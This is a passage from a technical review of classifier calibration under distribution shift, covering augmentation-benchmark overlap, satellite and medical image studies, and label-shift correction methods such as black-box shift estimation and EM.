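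By that standard, the newer image models have some real advantage. Hekler and colleagues report that the newer models' confidence moved less, relative to accuracy, than the older models' did. Even after recalibration, which removes the initial underconfidence, the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. The comparison on ImageNet-A deserves less weight, because its creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, and one of the older models was a ResNet-50.

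Nobody has established why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues mentioned architecture, pretraining and strong regularization as possible causes but did not separate their effects. Regularization is a plausible cause, since label smoothing and entropy regularization also lowered confidence in the experiments on eight imaging tasks.

The advantage did not extend to medical images. The researchers fine-tuned four of the architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, new or old. They infer that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar images, not from the architecture. The test covers only one dataset with simulated damage, but it shows that newer architectures do not behave this way on every task.

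The ranking of architectures also changed. Minderer and colleagues had found non-convolutional models among the best calibrated on ImageNet, but on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images without shift, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers. The ImageNet results would therefore be of little help to a hospital choosing between architectures.

ConvNeXt also had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images, and Hekler and colleagues recommend it, with temperature scaling, for practical use. Given their ImageNet-A result, however, the unscaled model may be the safer choice if large shifts are likely.

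### Satellite images under cloud

In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested 15 pretrained image networks, plus a simple baseline with random filters, on four satellite and aerial classification tasks. Eight of the networks were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on general photographs. The researchers trained only a new linear output layer on top of each unchanged network, as many users of such models do. They then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities. These shifts are artificial, although they imitate real conditions.

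The two groups of networks were almost equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images, but not under the third level of cloud.

| Pretraining | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, cloud level 3, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Average accuracy over all 16 fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at this level and 0.15 at the highest. Nearly every model became strongly overconfident, as in the 2019 results. This overconfidence was not cancelled out as it was in the ImageNet study, probably because these models were close to calibrated on clean images and had no initial underconfidence to offset it. For the same reason, a temperature fitted to clean images was probably close to 1, so it changed almost nothing under cloud.

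Ensembles helped less here than in the WILDS tests. Each ensemble had five output layers on the same frozen network, so misleading features from an image affected all five. For one satellite network, ensembling lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The Gaussian process output layer reduced overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off between calibration on familiar data and calibration on shifted data.

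Pretraining on satellite images made calibration worse under cloud, with the satellite-pretrained group having the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Lehmann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how little the satellite-pretrained networks' features changed. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the features was unchanged, corrupted and clean images scored about 0.82 for these networks and 0.61 for the others. If the features hardly change when a cloud hides the information needed for a right answer, nothing lowers the output layer's confidence.

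The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite-pretrained network, Panopticon, is an exception. Its features changed little, yet it made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The groups also differed in architecture, and the networks pretrained on general photographs had often seen blurred and recoloured images during training, which may have prepared them for the test. The result is compatible with the benefit of pretraining in the eight-task study, because that study compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on each task, while this one compared two kinds of pretraining.

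Overconfidence this large also undermines sending doubtful cases to a person. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. As the corruption became more severe, that gain shrank to zero, and for a few models accuracy fell slightly. Recalibrating with a single temperature could not easily fix this, because the models were both overconfident and poor at ranking their predictions by confidence.

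The satellite study and the 2021 ImageNet study differ on whether clean data can help choose a model. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on clean ImageNet images remained the best on several natural shifts. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 models by ECE on clean images and again under the third level of cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. That figure is imprecise with only 16 models, but the clean and shifted rankings also became less similar as sensor noise and motion blur grew more severe.

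The range of models probably explains the difference. The ImageNet study compared models from AlexNet (2012) to the best of 2021, and differences that large can persist under a shift. The satellite models were nearly tied on clean images, so their order there depended on small gaps. An engineer choosing among several good modern models usually faces similarly small gaps, and so needs to test the models on shifted data. Rankings under the third and fifth levels of cloud agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72, so a test at one severity can help predict the ranking at another. It may not help predict the ranking under a different kind of shift. A small Swin Transformer was the best-calibrated model under moderate and heavy cloud, but only average under motion blur.

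## Do data augmentation gains reflect robustness or overlap with the test?

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images, such as mirrored or cropped photographs, which keep their original labels. Stronger kinds of augmentation have greatly reduced both error and miscalibration on corruption benchmarks. Those gains may overstate robustness, because some of the alterations look like the corruptions in the test. On corruptions chosen to look different from the alterations, the gains in accuracy shrank but did not disappear.

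### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, alter a training image in three steps:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations each, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the image, and average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

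A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognizable. Blending adds variety while keeping the result close to the original.

For every training image, AugMix makes two altered versions. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss if the network's probabilities differ between the original and the two versions:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{orig}}(y) + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) .$$

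Here $p_1, p_2, p_3$ are the probabilities for the three images, $\bar p$ is their average, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same formula as the disagreement among ensemble members, but it compares one network's predictions for three images. It trains the network to make similar predictions despite the alterations.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on CIFAR-10-C. A wide residual network with standard augmentation (mirroring and cropping) misclassified 26.9% of the images. Random chains alone lowered this to 17.0%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of operations, which could also introduce overlap with the test.

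### Mixup

Mixup combines two training images, and it combines their labels too. Given images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the network trains on

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j , \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. If $\lambda = 0.7$, a benign slide blended with a slide of invasive carcinoma has a target of 0.7 for benign growth and 0.3 for invasive carcinoma. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, *mixup* (2017) notes, the method turns into ordinary training.

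These softened labels lower confidence even on unmixed images. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates the bias with a single-input logistic model. The label is positive in a quarter of cases at $x = -1$ and three quarters at $x = 1$. Ordinary training recovers both frequencies exactly, but mixup can't. The mixed targets lie on a straight line between the two frequencies while the model's curve bends, so mixup fits a flatter curve.

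The bias is tiny in that example. With equally common inputs and $\alpha = 1$, mixup gives a probability of about 0.748 at $x = 1$ instead of 0.75. The bias is larger when the labels are certain. If every case at $x = 1$ were positive and every case at $x = -1$ negative, ordinary training would push the confidence towards 1, while mixup would push it only to about 0.97.

### Effects on accuracy and calibration

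Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with four network architectures. They measured calibration by the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The table shows percentages averaged over the four architectures. AutoAugment chooses its operations by an automated search.

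| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix and mixup seem to improve calibration on corrupted images in different ways. With AugMix, classification error fell by 16.5 points and calibration error by 14.5. If a network's accuracy rose by 16.5 points while its average confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would fall by about that much, so AugMix's better calibration may come almost entirely from better accuracy. With mixup, calibration error fell by 11.6 points but classification error by only 5.5, so lower confidence probably accounts for much of the improvement. That would also explain why mixup more than doubled the calibration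 error on clean images.

Rahaman and Thiery give more evidence that mixup mainly lowers confidence on all inputs. Their ensembles became more overconfident farther from the training data, regardless of how much mixup they used. Fitting a temperature to each member almost erased the differences between weak and strong mixup. *On Mixup Training* (2019) had reported that mixup improves a single network's calibration. The results on clean CIFAR-10 images don't contradict this in general, because lowering confidence helps a network that is already overconfident enough.

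On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. On ImageNet-C, error measured relative to AlexNet's fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that AugMix improved calibration on ImageNet-C, but they published those results as a graph without exact figures. With AugMix and ensembling, calibration error stayed roughly steady as the corruptions became more severe, although the networks made more mistakes.

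### Measuring the overlap

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether such gains reflect similarity between the augmentations and the corruptions. They began with motion blur on CIFAR-10 images. None of their augmentations included blur, but networks trained on overlaid copies of geometrically altered images did much better on blurred images than a network trained on clean ones. Networks trained on colour changes did not. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

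To measure similarity, they used an image network trained with only standard augmentation. Let $h(x)$ be its last hidden layer's features for an image $x$. They represented each alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to these features, $f(t) = E_x[h(t(x)) - h(x)]$. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\| f(a) - E_c[f(c)] \bigr\| ,$$

where $A$ is a set of 100,000 random alterations produced by the method and the average runs over random versions of the corruption.

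They take the minimum because a network needs only a few similar training examples to do well on a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on images with impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. A distance between the averages of the two distributions would not have reflected this.

Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression. AugMix, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of the image, mostly followed the same trend.

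A correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes the gain, but another experiment varied the similarity directly. The researchers sampled 100,000 AugMix alterations and trained only on chosen subsets of them. Training on about 100 of the alterations most similar to the test corruptions was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, and the best such subsets beat it by about 1 point. Training only on the least similar ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

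*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to measure overlap between two corruptions without comparing features. The method trains one network on each corruption and checks whether each becomes more robust to the other. The score is 0 if neither network does and 1 if the corruptions overlap completely.

### Corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and, for each dataset, kept the ten farthest from the existing ones, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and waves. They set the severities so that a network trained with standard augmentation would make about as many errors as on the original benchmark. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The table gives error rates in percent.

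| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

AugMix kept 70% of its gain on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, while Patch Gaussian kept only a third on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on ImageNet. The two methods look equally good on ImageNet-C, but nearly all of Patch Gaussian's gain there depends on the benchmark containing noise.

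The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Five other ImageNet models that don't rely mainly on augmentation did about as well on them as on ImageNet-C, or slightly better.

The 60% may still be too favorable to AugMix. One of the ten new ImageNet corruptions, a kind of blue noise, looks like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure may have missed this similarity. Without the blue noise and the checkerboards, the standard network's error was 57.4% and AugMix's was 54.3%. This 3.1-point gain is about a third of the 8.9-point gain on ImageNet-C. Dropping corruptions after seeing the results is not a fair test either, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

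### What leaving out the test corruptions achieves

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They left changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness out of AugMix, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and they used no noise or blur. AugMix therefore never trains on the test corruptions themselves, so its gains can't come from memorizing them.

The precaution doesn't stop augmented images from resembling the test corruptions. AugMix can still overlay shifted copies of an image, which makes it look blurred, and it can solarize an image, which creates bright pixels like those of impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such similarities as carefully as exact matches.

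A network that learns to handle blur from shifted copies has still generalized, though only a little. Whether that is enough depends on the shift it will meet. If the tissue network trains on slides with artificially varied colours, it may cope well with another hospital's stain, and the overlap is not a problem for that use. But that success would be little evidence that the network could handle a scanner that adds stripes. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers hold back test images.

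Mintun and colleagues reported only accuracy results and did not measure whether AugMix's calibration gains shrink in the same way. AugMix's accuracy was 4.9 points lower on the dissimilar CIFAR-10 corruptions than on CIFAR-10-C. If its average confidence was the same on both sets, its signed ECE was also 4.9 points lower, meaning it was more overconfident. But its confidence may have fallen with its accuracy, which would have preserved its calibration.

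### Mixup and ensembles together

Mixup and ensembling each tend to improve calibration under shift. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that using both raised accuracy but often worsened calibration on clean images. The table gives the ECE of ensembles of four wide residual networks.

| Training of the members | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
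|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.138 |
| Mixup | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| AugMix | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.067 |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, mixup made the ensemble's ECE nearly eight times as large. Mixup had already made the members underconfident, and averaging lowers confidence further. Rahaman and Thiery saw the same with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, where networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 0.049 individually and 0.091 when averaged. Wen and colleagues also found this effect with label smoothing. For a BatchEnsemble on ImageNet, though, mixup raised the ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021.

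On corrupted images, however, the mixup ensembles were better calibrated than the standard ones. Their extra underconfidence offset some of the overconfidence caused by shift, as underconfidence did for the newer image models on ImageNet-C.

To remedy this, Wen and colleagues use mixup only for classes on which the network is currently overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare accuracy and confidence for each class on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, this turned mixup on for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and for cars and ships in less than 10%. The resulting ensembles were better calibrated than ordinary mixup ensembles on clean and corrupted images, but on clean images they were still worse calibrated than ensembles trained without mixup.

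AugMix does not alter labels, and it combined better with ensembling. It gave the lowest ECE in three of the four columns, though on clean CIFAR-100 images it more than doubled the standard ensemble's ECE. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each ensemble member on a different augmentation, along with some unaltered images. This improved accuracy and calibration on both familiar and shifted data.

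### Test-like images in web-scale training data

Large collections of web images can create the same overlap unintentionally. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, can classify images without further training and does well on sketches and artworks of ImageNet's classes. Such images are a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, the source of CLIP's training images.

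In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test sketches. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates, but only 35% of those without similar training images.

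That comparison can't establish the cause, since sketches that people copy often may also be easier to recognize. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on about 200 million images after removing the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than any image in ImageNet's training set was. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Highly similar images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

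The experiment removed only close matches to the test images, so if a test image was a sketch of a dog, other sketches of animals could remain in the training data. The result is good evidence that CLIP does more than recall near-copies, but it doesn't show how well CLIP would do if it had never seen a sketch.

Corruption benchmarks have a similar problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that web images already include blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so ImageNet-C may no longer be much of a shift for models trained on them. Their replacement benchmark, *LAION-C*, has six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C scored about 70 against the web-image dataset LAION, while ImageNet-C scored about 40.

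Models also made more mistakes on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence that the corruptions were unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues set the highest intensities so that either people or a particular Vision Transformer could only guess. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their old and new corruptions.

Li and colleagues also measured how much direct overlap can help. A large Vision Transformer pretrained on web images averaged 57% accuracy across the six distortions, and 88% after fine-tuning on training images with the same distortions. Even without such training, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, which is hard to explain by overlap alone.

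The studies of CLIP and LAION-C measured accuracy, not calibration. Still, the overlap is consistent with Hekler and colleagues' explanation of why their newer models' advantage on corrupted ImageNet images did not extend to skin lesions. Blurred photographs of everyday objects are common on the web, while those of skin lesions are presumably much rarer.

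## Can probabilities be corrected when class frequencies change?

If a shift changes only how often each class occurs, an engineer can correct a finished network by multiplying each class's probability by a factor that depends on the new class frequencies. Several methods can estimate those frequencies from unlabelled data. Both the correction and the estimates assume label shift, meaning that inputs within each class look the same as they did in training. When that assumption fails, the correction can make good probabilities bad.

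### The prior-ratio correction

Label shift is tractable because the only unknowns are the class frequencies, of which the tissue network has four. An arbitrary shift, by contrast, could change the relation between image and diagnosis differently for every possible image.

As before, $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the new one. Bayes' theorem gives $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, and the same holds for $q$. Label shift means that $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$, so dividing one equation by the other leaves

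$$q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y\, p(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p(k \mid x)} , \qquad w_y = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} .$$

Suppose a model trained on data with 50% disease gives a patient a 0.80 probability of disease, and the clinic using it has a prevalence of 10%. To correct this, we multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its frequency in the clinic to its frequency in the training data. This gives 0.80 × (0.10/0.50) = 0.16 for disease and 0.20 × (0.90/0.50) = 0.36 for no disease. The corrected probability of disease is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31.

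The correction changed the top answer from "disease" to "healthy", so it can improve accuracy as well as calibration. Temperature scaling could not have done this, because it doesn't change how the classes rank by probability.

The same derivation works with the network's output in place of the image, so a network that was calibrated for all its classes before the shift is still calibrated after the correction. But *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that multiplication can't raise a probability of zero. The ratio is also undefined for a class that never occurred in training.

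### Estimating the new frequencies from a confusion matrix

The clinic may not know its prevalence. Counting the network's positive predictions gives a biased estimate, because the network misses some cases and raises some false alarms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) removes this bias with a method called black-box shift estimation.

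A network's prediction $\hat y$ depends only on the input. If inputs within each class look the same as before, the network's error rates within each class are also the same, so

$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\; q(y = j) .$$

The left side is the share of new inputs that the network assigns to class $i$. The error rates on the right come from the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true classes on labelled held-out data. Each class adds one equation and one unknown frequency.

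Suppose a network detects 90% of diseased patients and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy ones. At the new clinic, 27% of its predictions are positive. The prevalence $\pi$ there satisfies $0.27 = 0.9\pi + 0.2(1 - \pi)$, so $\pi = 0.07/0.7 = 0.10$.

The true prevalence can also be higher than the share of positive predictions. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it labels 5% of patients positive. If the model detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of healthy patients, the actual prevalence is about 7%.

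The network doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated. Besides label shift, the method assumes that every class seen in use also occurred in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the network predicts "disease" at different rates for diseased and healthy patients. A related condition applies to any method. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) requires that no class's inputs be distributed like a mixture of other classes' inputs. If half of all carcinoma in situ slides looked like benign growth and half like invasive carcinoma, it would be impossible to determine how common carcinoma in situ was from any number of unlabelled slides.

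A weak network still gives noisy estimates. In the first example, 500 unlabelled patients give a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points for the prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.5, the standard error would be about 22 points, because the calculation divides by 0.1 instead of 0.7. For many classes, Lipton and colleagues' error bound similarly grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible, and it also grows with the size of the shift.

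### Expectation-maximisation

A confusion matrix built from top answers treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out its steps:

1. Start by assuming that the new class frequencies equal the old ones.
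2. Correct every prediction on the new data with the prior-ratio formula, using the current estimate of the frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class over all the new inputs. These averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The network that only uses whether nuclei are crowded was trained on 50% carcinoma, and it gives carcinoma a probability of 0.75 on crowded slides and 0.125 on the rest. At the new clinic, 36% of slides are crowded, so the first average is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35. Correcting for a carcinoma frequency of 35% changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.07, which average 0.27. The next estimates are 0.22 and 0.19, and the process settles at 0.10, the carcinoma rate in the earlier example of label shift. Black-box shift estimation gives the same answer here because this network has only two outputs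 and its top answer is different for each.

The procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general way to find the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood in this case has no local peaks below its maximum where the search could get stuck.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated first

EM relies on the network's probabilities being accurate. If the network were slightly overconfident, giving carcinoma 0.80 on crowded slides and 0.05 on the rest, EM would estimate the frequency of carcinoma at about 17% instead of 10%, and the corrected probability for a crowded slide would be 0.44 instead of 0.25. Black-box shift estimation would still give 10%, because the network's top answers would be the same.

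Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the network before running EM. They found that ordinary temperature scaling often left the average probability of a class too high or too low, so they added one bias term $b_j$ per class:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T + b_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T + b_i}} .$$

They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling, and fit $T$ and the biases by minimizing NLL on held-out data from the training distribution.

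To compare methods, they resampled test images to change the class frequencies. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew the new frequencies at random, using a setting that made a few classes very common and the others rare. They ran 100 experiments per setting. For photographs of the retina, they raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios $w_y$. The regularized version of black-box shift estimation, which others proposed in 2019, discourages ratios far from 1.

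| Estimator | Recalibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| EM | Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| EM | Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Black-box | None | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Black-box | Bias-corrected | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Regularized black-box | None | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| Regularized black-box | Bias-corrected | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

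EM was the worst method on all three datasets without recalibration, but bias correction made it the best overall. When the shift on CIFAR-100 was mild, the regularized black-box method still had a slightly lower error (0.073 against 0.088).

ECE would not have predicted these results. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 0.010 after plain temperature scaling and 0.009 after the bias-corrected version, yet EM's error was about 30 times as large with plain temperature scaling. This can happen because ECE only measures calibration for the model's top answer, while the correction requires accurate probabilities for every class.

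EM also needs the old class frequencies, and taking them from the labels can greatly reduce accuracy. If a network gives a class an average probability of 5% when only 2% of the labels belong to it, EM will estimate a shift even on data from the original source. Alexandari and colleagues therefore use the network's average probabilities on held-out data as the old frequencies. With these, EM after plain temperature scaling raised accuracy on the retina photographs by 2 to 3 points. When they used the label frequencies instead, accuracy fell by 65 points in one test and 92 in another. With bias-corrected scaling, the choice made no difference, because fitting the bias terms makes the two sets of frequencies equal.

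Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain these results mathematically in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They prove that EM's estimate converges to the true frequencies if the network is calibrated for all classes and the confusion matrix built from its probabilities is invertible. Otherwise, their bound on the error includes one part that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ unlabelled inputs, and another that is proportional to the network's calibration error and can't be reduced by adding unlabelled data.

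Garg and colleagues tested EM with bias-corrected scaling on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The alternatives had 2 to 10 times as much squared error, depending on the size of the shift. To find out why, they ran the same likelihood method on probabilities taken from a confusion matrix, and it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. EM's advantage therefore comes from detail in the probabilities that a confusion matrix discards.

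Newer work also supports the importance of calibration. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* found that EM's estimates got worse as calibration did, especially when the probabilities were underconfident. The estimates were still much closer to the true frequencies than those made without correction. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, study data that arrive in a stream. They use a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the class frequencies, so the main classifier doesn't have to be good at both classification and frequency estimation.

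### Measuring calibration without labels

The ratios $w_y$ can also show how badly calibrated a network has become. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, sort predictions into bins and estimate how often class $i$ is correct in each:

$$\hat R_{b,i} = \frac{w_i\; n_{b,i}/n}{m_b/m} .$$

Here $n_{b,i}$ is the number of labelled held-out examples of class $i$ in bin $b$, out of $n$ in all, and $m_b$ is the number of new, unlabelled inputs in that bin, out of $m$.

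Suppose a model gives 100 of 1,000 held-out patients a disease probability of about 0.80, and 80 of those 100 have the disease. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, patients with the disease become 0.2 times as common and patients without it 1.8 times as common. Among 1,000 new patients, we would then expect about 52 to receive a probability near 0.80, of whom 80 × 0.2 = 16 have the disease and 20 × 1.8 = 36 do not. If about 52 do receive it, the estimated frequency of disease among them is 16/52 = 0.31, so the model's 0.80 is too high by 0.49.

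Popordanoska and colleagues tested this on networks trained on data in which some classes were ten times as common as others, then used on balanced data. The estimates were reliable across networks of different depths and improved when the true ratios replaced the estimated ones. On CIFAR-100, the regularized black-box method worked better than EM with bias-corrected scaling, so Alexandari and colleagues' ranking doesn't hold for every kind of imbalance.

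The same team's *LaSCal* (2024) uses such an estimate to recalibrate a network for the new data without needing labels for it. It preserves accuracy by keeping each top answer the same, but this limits how far it can correct the probabilities. For the patient above, it can't lower the probability of disease from 0.80 to below 0.50, although the correct probability is 0.31.

### Prediction sets

A model can output a set of classes instead of a probability. The set should contain the right class with, say, 90% probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets using held-out labelled data. For each example, it ranks the classes from most to least likely and cuts off the list, with the cutoff set so that the lists include the true class for 90% of the held-out examples.

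Label shift breaks the coverage guarantee of prediction sets because coverage differs between classes. If the sets contain the true label for 98% of benign slides and 82% of carcinoma slides, coverage is 90% when the two classes are equally common but about 85% when four in five slides show carcinoma.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, restore the coverage by weighting each held-out example by $w_y$ when they choose the cutoff. With exact ratios, coverage is at least 90% on average, however poor the network is. With estimated ratios, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. They tested the method on wine-quality ratings, changing the frequencies of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Unweighted sets fell well short of the intended coverage. Sets weighted with the true ratios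 closely matched it, and those with estimated ratios came slightly below.

Another option is to choose a separate cutoff for each class. Coverage is then 90% within every class, so it stays at 90% for any mixture of classes, and nobody has to estimate the new frequencies. However, each class needs enough held-out examples of its own.

*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) suggests using part of any labelled data available from the new setting to learn better probabilities before building the prediction sets. It argues that correcting only for class frequencies isn't enough because the original probabilities were miscalibrated even without a shift.

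### When appearance within a class changes too

Lipton, Alexandari, Garg and their colleagues all created their shifts by resampling images according to class, so label shift held by construction. It may not hold in practice. For example, cancers found by screening may be smaller and at an earlier stage than those in referred patients, and so harder to detect. The new clinic may also use a stain that makes healthy tissue look suspicious.

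The table shows the prevalence estimate that black-box shift estimation would give in each case if the true prevalence is 10% and the engineer still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2.

| What changes besides prevalence | Positive predictions | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.6 | 24% | 6% |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.3 | 36% | 23% |

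If the sensitivity $s$ changes by $\Delta s$ and the false-positive rate $f$ by $\Delta f$, the error in the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{\pi\,\Delta s + (1 - \pi)\,\Delta f}{s - f} .$$

For a rare disease, a change in the false-positive rate matters far more. At a true prevalence of 1%, a rise of 2 percentage points in that rate raises the estimated prevalence to 3.8%, nearly four times the true value.

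The correction can also make correct probabilities wrong. If the crowded-nuclei example is really covariate shift, the network needs no correction, but EM would still lower the probability of carcinoma on crowded slides from 0.75 to 0.25. This would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.25 and cut accuracy from 0.83 to 0.65. For calibration, this mistake is as bad as leaving label shift uncorrected. Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold, which seems too optimistic for a case like this.

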